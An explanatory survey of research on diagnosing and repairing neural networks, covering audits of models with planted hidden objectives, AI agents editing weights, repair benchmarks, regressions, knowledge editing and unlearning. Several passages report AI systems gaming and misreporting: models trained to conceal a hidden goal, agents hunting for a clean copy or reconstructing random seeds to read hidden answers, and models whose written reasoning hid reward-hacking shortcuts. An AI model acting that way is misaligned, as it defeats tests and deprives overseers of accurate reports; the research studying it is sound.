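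A repair can also make the map less reliable. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that after an edit to one fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but barely changed on neighbouring facts. Retraining the transcoder on the edited model with general text did not restore the score. The map is therefore least reliable for the edited fact, where an engineer would need it to check how the repaired model now produces its answer.

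### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure whether such tools help an investigation by planting the cause of a failure in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the result does not show whether the weights or the data helped more.

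Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that describes internal signals in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of a signal, a second copy tries to rebuild the signal from the description alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt signal match the original. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the Marks model's behaviour more effectively than agents without it, and could do so without the training data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

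Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more cases. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

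| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| The tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Internal signals pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internal signals. Pushing those signals towards honesty made the results worse because the models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and in 1 without them, but it did so in 15 runs with two of the prompting tools.

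The effect of internal tools depended greatly on how the model was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by more than three points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how well an agent could find that bias through conversation. Some audits may therefore mainly test how freely a model talks about what its trainers planted.

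*Pando* (2026) controls for this by training models to explain their decisions accurately, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were accurate, asking the model questions worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or misleading, better predictions came from methods that use gradients to estimate which parts of the input affect the answer. Internal tools may therefore be most useful when a model's explanations can't be trusted, though even then not every tool helps.

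### Explaining a behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a trace of its subject in the model's signals even on unrelated prompts, so an agent can look for concepts that seem out of place. A natural failure may depend on an ordinary feature of the prompt that wouldn't look suspicious.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied such failures by editing prompts. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that adds `min` to a random whole number from 0 to `max` − 1. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` gives values from 2 to 11, but the model described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently misled the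 model about the range.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and a third tool that answers questions about internal signals all failed to improve its predictions. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

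The test excluded activation patching because patching would come close to running the experiment that the model was supposed to predict. The test also covered only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, where internal tools are least necessary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a natural failure that they traced with help from a tool that describes a model's internal signals. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues accept this cause but found that a language model could propose it from a description of the behaviour alone. The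 tool may have saved time by directing the search, but the case does not show that the researchers needed it.

A full investigation by editing prompts costs about one to two dollars, and each explanation comes with an experiment. But this method finds what triggers a failure, not the mechanism inside the network that produces it. Renaming the parameters corrects the answer for one script but doesn't change the weights, so the next script with a `max` and a `min` may produce the same error.

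## Can AI agents find and repair faulty weights?

To correct every such script at once, an engineer would have to find the right weights among the model's billions and change them. In November 2026, a team at MIT reported that a general-purpose AI model could do this on small networks, and other researchers tested the claim within weeks. The best AI agents can now undo most of the damage that researchers deliberately introduce into a network. There is much less evidence on whether they can repair faults that arise during training.

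### Repairing a car's controller in one reply

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to read, repair or write them. In this approach, which they call weight-space programming, the model reasons about what the weights compute and edits them directly, instead of running a training program that adjusts them.

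One network controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp, but the car always drove into the ramp and stalled. Astra received the weights as text and proposed an edit in a single reply, without tools. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, reports that the edit changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights (3.5%). The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls the measurement solid but notes that it covers only one task and one edit.

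Kundu tried the same kind of repair with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on two networks that failed every time. One never got its car to the flag, and the other left a lunar lander hovering. Single edits raised the success rate to 100% for the car and 85.6% for the lander, again over 1,024 episodes each. However, both edited networks used textbook control methods, so Claude may have replaced the old solution with a known one without working out why the old one failed. That kind of repair is still useful where a textbook solution exists.

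### Stopping a language model's loops

The MIT team also asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights, better at mathematics. The model often gets stuck repeating itself, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the repair from the published logs.

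Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version that loops. Astra ran the texts through the model and recorded each token's list of numbers at one layer. It then subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "loop direction", u.

Each MLP ends in a table of weights. The model multiplies every column of this table by a signal and adds the results to the token's list of numbers. A column w that points partly along u can therefore push the model towards looping. The size of the push is uᵀw, and Astra changed the column to

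new w = w − α(uᵀw)u.

Setting α to 1 removes the push. Setting it to 6 turns a push of +1 into one of −5. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |

The random direction, used as a control, barely helped, so the improvement must have depended on u and not on disturbing the weights in general. The final edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

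Kundu used Claude to raise the same model's score from 6.7% to 58.1% with a different edit. Claude changed only the output, making the model's choice of the next token more random and adjusting the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the reasoning. The extra randomness alone produced about a third of the gain. Two edits in different places stopped the same failure, so neither success shows where the loops come from. Similarly, Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing any of several layers.

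### Understanding or search?

According to Barry, Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing columns and values of α by trial and error. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution within stated limits. It took a few minutes at most and matched Astra's scores on mathematics while changing an eighth as many weights. But the program started from the layers and the direction that Astra had found, so it did not replace the whole diagnosis.

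Other critics doubt that the method was new. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique for pushing a model's internal signals in a chosen direction. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have done the same. Honnibal (2026) adds in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python programs for this repair, whereas it named games and fixed the car by reading raw numbers. These are fair objections to the claim that AI models read weights in some new way. They matter less to an engineer with a broken model, who would still find an agent that works like a competent researcher useful.

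Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested weight reading in isolation. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as text and described what they had learned. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it correctly found that the output weights fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. It also said that three networks trained on pictures of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10.

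Ahmed concludes that Claude combined correct arithmetic with memories of famous datasets, and warns that a successful edit may likewise come from trial and error. Ahmed did not test editing, though, and trial and error is a poor explanation for the car repair because Astra could not try anything before it replied. The Qwen repair involved both a sensible hypothesis and a long search.

### Planted bugs with a known answer

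Repairs like these are hard to grade because nobody knows what the correct weights would have been. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, avoided this problem by damaging working networks. They collected 42 public networks, each with 1 million to 230 million weights, for tasks such as processing text, labelling images and recognising speech. An AI agent planted two or three bugs in every network, changing at most 3% of its weights. The bugs move weights, reorder them or reverse their signs without deleting any, so an exact repair always exists.

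The bugs also had to be hard to find and work around. The changed weights had to look normal. Shortcuts such as refitting a layer had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing any single bug had to recover less than 20% of it. The agent that planted the bugs also had to repair them itself, with the same tools and time that a tested agent would get.

Faro and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits and gets 98% of them right. One bug flips six units in the first layer from left to right, so that each responds to the mirror image of its usual pen stroke. The other makes the second layer read the outputs of those six units in the wrong order. Fixing only one of the bugs barely helps.

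Faro and colleagues then tested 19 AI models as repair agents. Each agent had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, which are runs of the network on a batch of inputs. It could read every weight and edit up to 3% of them, but it could not compute gradients or train the network. The researchers did not tell the agent that the network was damaged. They showed it the current score and the original network's score, but presented the latter as the score of another network with the same architecture.

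They measured success on hidden examples as the share of the lost performance that the agent won back:

recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified).

In one example, the original network scores 71%, the bugs lower this to 12%, and the agent brings it back to 49%. The agent has recovered (49 − 12) / (71 − 12) = 37/59, or 63%, of the lost score, which would fall short of the 75% needed to count the problem as solved. The agent does not have to restore the original weights, because different weights can compute the same function.

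| Model | Mean recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | 11.0% | 0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, depending on the run, including 13 that no other model solved. Eleven problems remain unsolved. Progress has been fast. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and its much better successor followed on 17 November.

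### Correct edits that agents undid

Most agents got close to the bugs. In at least two thirds of their attempts, 13 of the 19 models edited a damaged table of weights or correctly guessed that a layer was damaged. This standard is generous because random guesses are often right. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a layer, it was right 85% of the time, but a random choice among similar layers would have been right 60% of the time.

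The most common failure came next, when an agent edited a damaged part, saw no improvement and undid the edit. In 85% of these cases the edit had not raised the score, as one would expect from the design of the bugs. The counterfactual test can mislead an investigator in the same way when there are two defects.

In one text classifier with two bugs, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 found and fixed the first bug. Claude undid the fix because the score had not changed, while Astra kept it because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and went on to solve the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of their edits that brought no immediate gain, while most other models kept between a quarter and a third.

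Agents also lost time investigating symptoms rather than their causes. Many proposed refitting the network's output because its scores looked wrong, but the bug was rarely there. GPT-6.2 Astra once spent 19 of its 25 minutes on a layer that wasn't broken before it found the faulty one.

Agents did much better with more time. When Faro and colleagues allowed two hours and 1,000 forward passes on nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon's recovery rose from 25% to 83%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 27% to 58%. Neon typically used only 93 of the passes, so the extra time probably explains the improvement. The main results therefore measure speed as well as skill, and an investigator with a week could expect more from the weaker models than the table suggests.

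### When the weights alone determine the answer

Faro and colleagues always had an original network to compare with. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) asked what happens when the correct answer depends on something the agent can't see. Their benchmark, WEBench, has 210 kinds of task, including repairing, merging and compressing small networks. GPT-6 Astra attempted each instance once, with at most 50 network runs and no training.

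| What determines the correct answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| The weights and the task statement | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 |

The gap was even wider for repairs. Astra passed all 59 repair tasks in which the weights determined the answer, but only 25 of the 79 that depended on unseen data.

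One task of the easier kind used a network with six counters. Astra had to give the exact number of steps after which each output repeats. That number can exceed ten trillion, but one run shows only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and calculated when the counters would line up, just as counters with periods of 4 and 6 line up every 12 steps. It passed all 20 instances without running the network. The task statement is a complete specification, and anyone can check an answer with arithmetic.

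Another task started with a network that recognises 20 breeds of cat and dog. Without seeing any photographs, Astra had to rewrite the last layer so that it predicted ten classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. Astra tried this on ten networks and failed on all of them, each time giving every new class roughly the average of the two breeds' weights. If a photograph scores 8 for its own breed and 2 for the similar one, the averaged class scores 5 and loses to an unrelated class that scores 6. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works on eight of the ten networks.

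Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani then added one fact to the task statement, that the signals entering the last layer are never negative. Astra found the better rule by itself and passed eight of ten. It could already do the mathematics, but it had relied on an untested assumption about how the network would behave on photographs. In another group of 43 repair attempts, Astra chose the size of its correction by judgement without running the repaired network, and 31 failed.

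With a precise specification, an agent can find its own mistakes before it submits a repair. Without one, it has to guess how the network will behave, and it can't easily tell a wrong guess from a right one. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks with unseen data also involved trained weights, while many of the others used weights written by a program. Still, among tasks with trained weights, Astra failed 31% of the time when the correct answer depended on unseen data and 6% of the time when it did not.

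GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 of 30 selected instances, while the older GPT-6 Astra passed 13. On the 15 instances that involved unseen photographs, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14 and GPT-6 Astra passed one. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers picked instances on which GPT-6 Astra had done badly. It had passed 59% of all instances of the same ten tasks.

Even so, missing data is less of an obstacle than the older model's failures suggested. One reason is that a trained network keeps traces of its data. Some layers store how much their signals varied during training, and GPT-6 Astra used these figures to work out how colours in the photographs vary together. It then adapted a network to photographs with missing colour values and passed 49 of 50 instances. This method cannot recover anything the training data never contained, such as the torn batteries at the recycling plant.

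### Faults from moving a network

Some faults in weights resemble planted bugs. When engineers move a network to a new system, a conversion program may store a table of weights in the wrong order, or the new system may swap red and blue in every picture. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted such faults in four vision models and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find and undo them. After the first round, they did not tell the agent whether anything was wrong, and they included 21 healthy models, none of which the agent changed.

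The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models. A correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 cases, and a wrong diagnosis never did. Li and colleagues checked the agent's written explanations separately, so these results are better evidence that diagnosis matters than a rise in score alone would be.

They also tested whether the job needs an agent at all. They wrote an ordinary script using their knowledge of the kinds of fault, and it repaired 30 of 48 faulty models for outlining and detecting objects, while the agent repaired 33. On five kinds of fault that the script did not cover, the agent repaired 15 of 15 models and the script repaired 4. An engineer who knows what usually goes wrong can therefore use a script, like the conventional repair algorithms that predate such agents, but the agent is worth using when nobody knows the kind of fault.

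The agent did worse when one fault hid another, or when it had to work out the original order of hundreds of shuffled channels. It also missed small faults in a model that stores no record of its normal internal signals. When Li and colleagues supplied such a record, it stopped missing them. An engineer could save this record before moving a network, which is much easier than writing a specification for each weight.

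### Planted faults and natural ones

In nearly all these tests, a healthy version of the network had existed and the damage could be reversed. An agent could succeed by restoring that version, and some tried to do so directly. In *Bench the Weights*, six models searched the computer for a clean copy, but there was none. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, GPT-6 Astra reconstructed the random numbers used to set a network's starting weights and got the hidden answers from them. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded those results and rebuilt the tasks.

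A network with a natural fault usually has no healthy version to return to. The recycling plant's network never recognised torn batteries, so rearranging its weights would not restore that ability. The damage may also extend beyond 3% of the weights. Agents in *Bench the Weights* knew what score a healthy network could reach. The plant's engineers would not know how well any network could do on torn batteries until they had collected photographs and tried.

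Another limit is the size of the models tested. The trained networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 weights, and the largest in *Bench the Weights* has 230 million, far fewer than the leading language models have. Nobody has yet shown that an agent can find a few misplaced weights in a model as large as those.

The car and Qwen repairs dealt with natural failures, but Qwen could already solve many of the problems once it stopped looping. Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Kundu's edits to that model did not help. An edit can remove a fault that blocks an existing ability, but there is little evidence so far that it can give a language model an ability it lacks.

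Agents are also poor at telling these two situations apart. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) mixed difficult but possible repairs with requests that needed knowledge the network had never learned, and asked agents to refuse the impossible ones. Three Claude models did about as well as random guessing, and the other two models tested, GPT-6.1 Sol and a DeepSeek model, scored lower. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. For now, an agent asked to repair the battery network might spend its whole budget rearranging weights when the supplier needs new photographs.

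## Do repairs work without breaking something else?

The supplier of the recycling plant's network could retrain it on photographs of torn batteries or weaken the signal that responds to shiny cylinders. The plant could also leave the network unchanged and weigh every object the network labels a can. Any of these fixes would probably keep the same battery out of the crusher next time. The other two checks, whether a fix also prevents related failures and whether it breaks anything that worked before, are harder to pass.

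### Repairs and the causes they assume

An engineer who chooses a method of repair is also choosing, often without saying so, an explanation of what went wrong.

| What the engineer changes | Assumed cause | At the recycling plant |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by training on selected data | The data had a gap, or training failed to learn part of it | Add photographs of torn batteries |
| One layer | That layer learned its job badly | Adjust the layer that turns signals into labels |
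| Chosen neurons | A few neurons respond wrongly | Damp the signal for shiny cylinders |
| An instruction or filter outside the network | None | Pull any "can" heavier than 30 grams off the belt |

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 published methods that change the network itself. HUDD and Apricot are among those that retrain the whole network. HUDD groups the pictures the network got wrong by the internal signals they produced, then retrains on pictures that resemble a typical member of each group. Apricot trains about 20 copies of the network on different parts of the data, then moves the original's weights towards copies that get a failed case right and away from copies that get it wrong.

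The layer method 3M-DNN splits the network into sections and searches for the smallest change to one section that corrects the failure. Some layer methods come with a mathematical guarantee for a stated set of inputs. The neuron method Arachne uses gradients to find weights that affect the failed cases more than the correct ones, then searches for better values for those weights. NeuRecover, another neuron method, looks through saved versions of the network for one that got the failed case right, and compares it with the current version to choose which weights to change.

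A filter or instruction works whatever the cause, so engineers can add one before diagnosing the fault. OpenAI has patched a model's unwanted habit by adding an instruction to its prompt. But the fault remains in the weights, so a plant that buys the same network without the scale will still crush batteries.

### Sixteen methods on the same tests

You and colleagues cite interviews in which industry engineers gave two reasons for not using repair methods. Researchers had tested the methods on different data, sometimes including the data used for the repair, and had paid little attention to side effects.

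The comparison was designed to answer both objections. It covered six whole-network methods, two layer methods and eight neuron methods, on five sets of images. The networks ranged from an 8-layer network that read handwritten digits with 97.9% accuracy to a 249-layer network that classified ImageNet photographs with 71.7% accuracy. Each method could learn from a repair set. You et al. then chose its best version on a second set of images, measured that version on a third, and repeated everything three times.

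| Part changed | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Correct cases broken, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| One layer | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Chosen neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

A relative change of +0.17% would take a network from 80% accuracy to about 80.14%. The averages also make the whole-network methods look better than they are, because You and colleagues left out the 5 of 30 trials (six methods on five datasets) in which accuracy fell by more than 10%. The layer averages come from only six trials, because neither layer method worked on every network.

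For the column of corrected errors, the "repair rate" formula that You and colleagues print divides the corrected cases by all test cases, but their values make sense only as a share of the cases the network originally got wrong. Apricot's repair rate on the handwritten digits was above 70%, although the network had misread only 2.1% of them. Correcting 70% of those errors would fix about 1.5% of all the digits. Apricot also broke 0.39%, so accuracy should rise by about 1.1 percentage points, close to the reported gain of about 1.2. The broken cases are counted as a share of all test cases, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the net change in accuracy.

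Only 11 of the 63 trials that You and colleagues counted corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-network methods. Results also got worse as networks grew. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on the digits to 2.62% on a harder set of small photographs. On ImageNet, Apricot damaged the network too badly for its result to be counted, and neuron methods that search for new values corrected at most 0.34% of the errors.

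No method corrected many errors without breaking something else. HUDD was one of the best at raising accuracy, but it made networks easier to fool with slightly altered images. INNER, a neuron method, reduced unequal treatment of racial groups in a face-recognition network by about a third. But after it repaired a digit-recognition network, attackers could fool that network 99.7% of the time.

This is fairly strong evidence against expecting any of these methods to repair a network without breaking something else, at least for image classifiers. The study by You and colleagues included no language models, and the methods they tested date from 2019 to 2024, before anyone used AI agents for repairs. No one has yet run the same test on those agents. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro and colleagues graded agents on how much of the overall score they recovered, but that score can rise even when a repair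 introduces new errors.

### Regressions behind a rising score

Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 test cases right. A fix corrects 200 of the errors but breaks 150 cases that used to be right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%, but those figures alone don't show the 150 regressions.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips and measure them with the negative flip rate:

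negative flip rate = cases that went from right to wrong / all test cases.

Consider a model that gets 9,000 of 10,000 test cases right. A fix corrects 200 of the 1,000 errors, a repair rate of 20%, but breaks 150 cases that the model previously got right, or 1.5% of all cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. An engineer needs both rates because the change in accuracy shows only the difference between cases corrected and cases broken. A fix that corrected 50 cases and broke none would also raise accuracy to 90.5%.

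Real repairs can change far more answers than the change in accuracy suggests. You et al. report that Editable Training, a whole-network method, corrected 36.49% of errors but broke 12.39% of cases. These figures appear to come from a network that was wrong on 34.5% of its test images. If so, the method corrected about 12.6% of all the images and broke about 12.4%, so a quarter of them switched between right and wrong while accuracy hardly changed.

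Retraining causes regressions even when nobody is trying to fix anything. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of ImageNet photographs, but they gave different answers on 10.4%. If half of those differences are regressions, replacing one copy with the other causes regressions on about 5.2% of the photographs. A supplier who retrains from scratch with photographs of torn batteries should therefore expect regressions unrelated to batteries.

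Starting a repair from the network's existing weights helps avoid breaking other cases. In the comparison by You and colleagues, DeepRepair, which fine-tunes the network on extra pictures made to look like the failed ones, broke 0.48% of cases on average, while Apricot broke 2.25%. By contrast, *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate for the common practice of going back to a general pretrained model and fine-tuning it on the old and new data together.

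Yan and colleagues found a way to retrain with fewer regressions. They add a term to the loss that penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, and penalise it more where the old one was right:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (α + β × r) × distance between the outputs.

For each training example, r is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The numbers λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet, ordinary retraining of a smaller network broke 6.44% of cases. The extra term cut this to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight to examples that the old network got right instead cut the share of broken cases only to 5.72%.

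Averaging the answers of several networks reduced regressions further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many weights. In a study by You and colleagues, taking a vote between the original and repaired networks also reduced side effects. They concede that voting does not fix the underlying problem, and the operator has to keep running the faulty network.

An update can do damage even if its negative flip rate is zero. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that an updated network still gets right but that an attacker can now alter slightly to make it fail. These inputs count as unchanged on an ordinary test set.

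The people who rely on the network should decide how many regressions are acceptable. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, define a successful repair as one that brings the failure below a set level without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount. Their method usually lowered accuracy by less than 2%. A loss of two percentage points means 200 more errors per 10,000 cases, not counting regressions offset by corrections elsewhere. That may be acceptable for removing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker control the network's answer, but it fails the third check of the stricter standard for a verified fix.

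### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a repaired network passes every test. Engineers can calculate how much confidence that justifies. If the network fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

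The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.06%, or six failures in 10,000 cases. To show that a network fails less than once in a million cases, engineers need about three million tests with no failures. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about 4,200 hours to check them all, or two years of full-time work.

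If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes 4.7 million tests. If the engineers then repair the network, they have to start testing again, because the earlier tests were passed with different weights.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the cases the network will meet in use. A thousand frames from one video of the same battery count for little more than one test. Random sampling also finds few rare cases. If one object in 10,000 on the belt is a torn battery, three million randomly chosen objects include only about 300. If the network handles all 300 correctly, the plant can conclude only that it fails on less than 1% of torn batteries. The plant would learn more about its fix by collecting 3,000 torn batteries than by filming the belt for another month.

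Regressions take less work to find than errors in general. A case can go from right to wrong only if the old and new networks give different answers, so engineers can run both on unlabelled pictures and have people check only the disagreements. If the two differ on 2% of three million pictures, people have to check 60,000, which takes about 83 hours at five seconds each. This method cannot find errors where both networks give the same wrong answer.

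### Facts that should change together

A repaired model may answer every phrasing of the original question correctly and still fail on questions that depend on the answer. If an engineer edits a language model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also say that the tower is in France. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects and present a test of them built from about 4,000 edits.

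In one example from Cohen and colleagues, an edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling. The edited model should then name Prince as that person's sibling, and should name the invented sibling when a question uses Prince's full name. It should still correctly name Prince's real sister and mother. The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only follow-up questions for which the unedited model could already state the facts involved.

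Researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, on models with up to 20 billion weights. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. The edits nearly always carried over to a subject's other names, but often not to logical consequences. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for famous ones, which have many more connected facts.

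Cohen and colleagues sampled follow-up questions that three models failed after ROME edits. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they declined to answer or gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer. The edits had disturbed the related facts without updating them, so many of these failures were new faults.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for 100 edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT got 18.8% of the logical consequences right, the newer AlphaEdit got 21.0%, and SUIT's own method got 25.7%. All three scored zero on questions that lead to the edited fact through another fact, such as asking for the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label.

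*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes that an edit spreads from one fact to another when the two have similar gradients, meaning that the same changes to the weights would affect both. Logically related facts may depend on different weights, while unrelated facts may share some, so an edit can fail to update a related fact or alter an unrelated one. In a database, a programmer can link a city to its country once and every later query will use that link, but a language model has no such explicit link.

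Cohen and colleagues got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", so the model could infer the consequences. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on one model and 29 on another. If only a handful of facts need correcting, adding them to every prompt may therefore be a better repair than editing the network.

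### Removed or only hidden

A behaviour can also disappear from every test while the network keeps the ability to produce it. For example, a network might have an excellent battery detector connected to the "battery" label with a weight of 1. If an engineer sets that weight to 0, the network stops answering "battery", but the detector is still there. A few training steps could restore the connection, whereas a network that had never learned about batteries would need many photographs to learn to recognise them.

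This difference matters when developers use machine unlearning to remove private records or dangerous instructions from a model. They can test the result by briefly retraining the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then asking about others that were not in the retraining text. If the model answers correctly and could not have guessed, its weights must still have held those facts. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from language models this way. Unlearning had only made the knowledge harder to reach, which may stop a casual user but not someone who can retrain the model.

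Training can also hide a behaviour by accident. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts mistakenly applied to the written reasoning too. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, according to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

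The solutions themselves showed the opposite. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

Google also had a similar run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, which is close to a counterfactual test. In that run, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though it comes from one small run and does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

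Leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models with a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier outputs. The models still learned to take shortcuts, while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

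## When can a fix to a neural network be proved?

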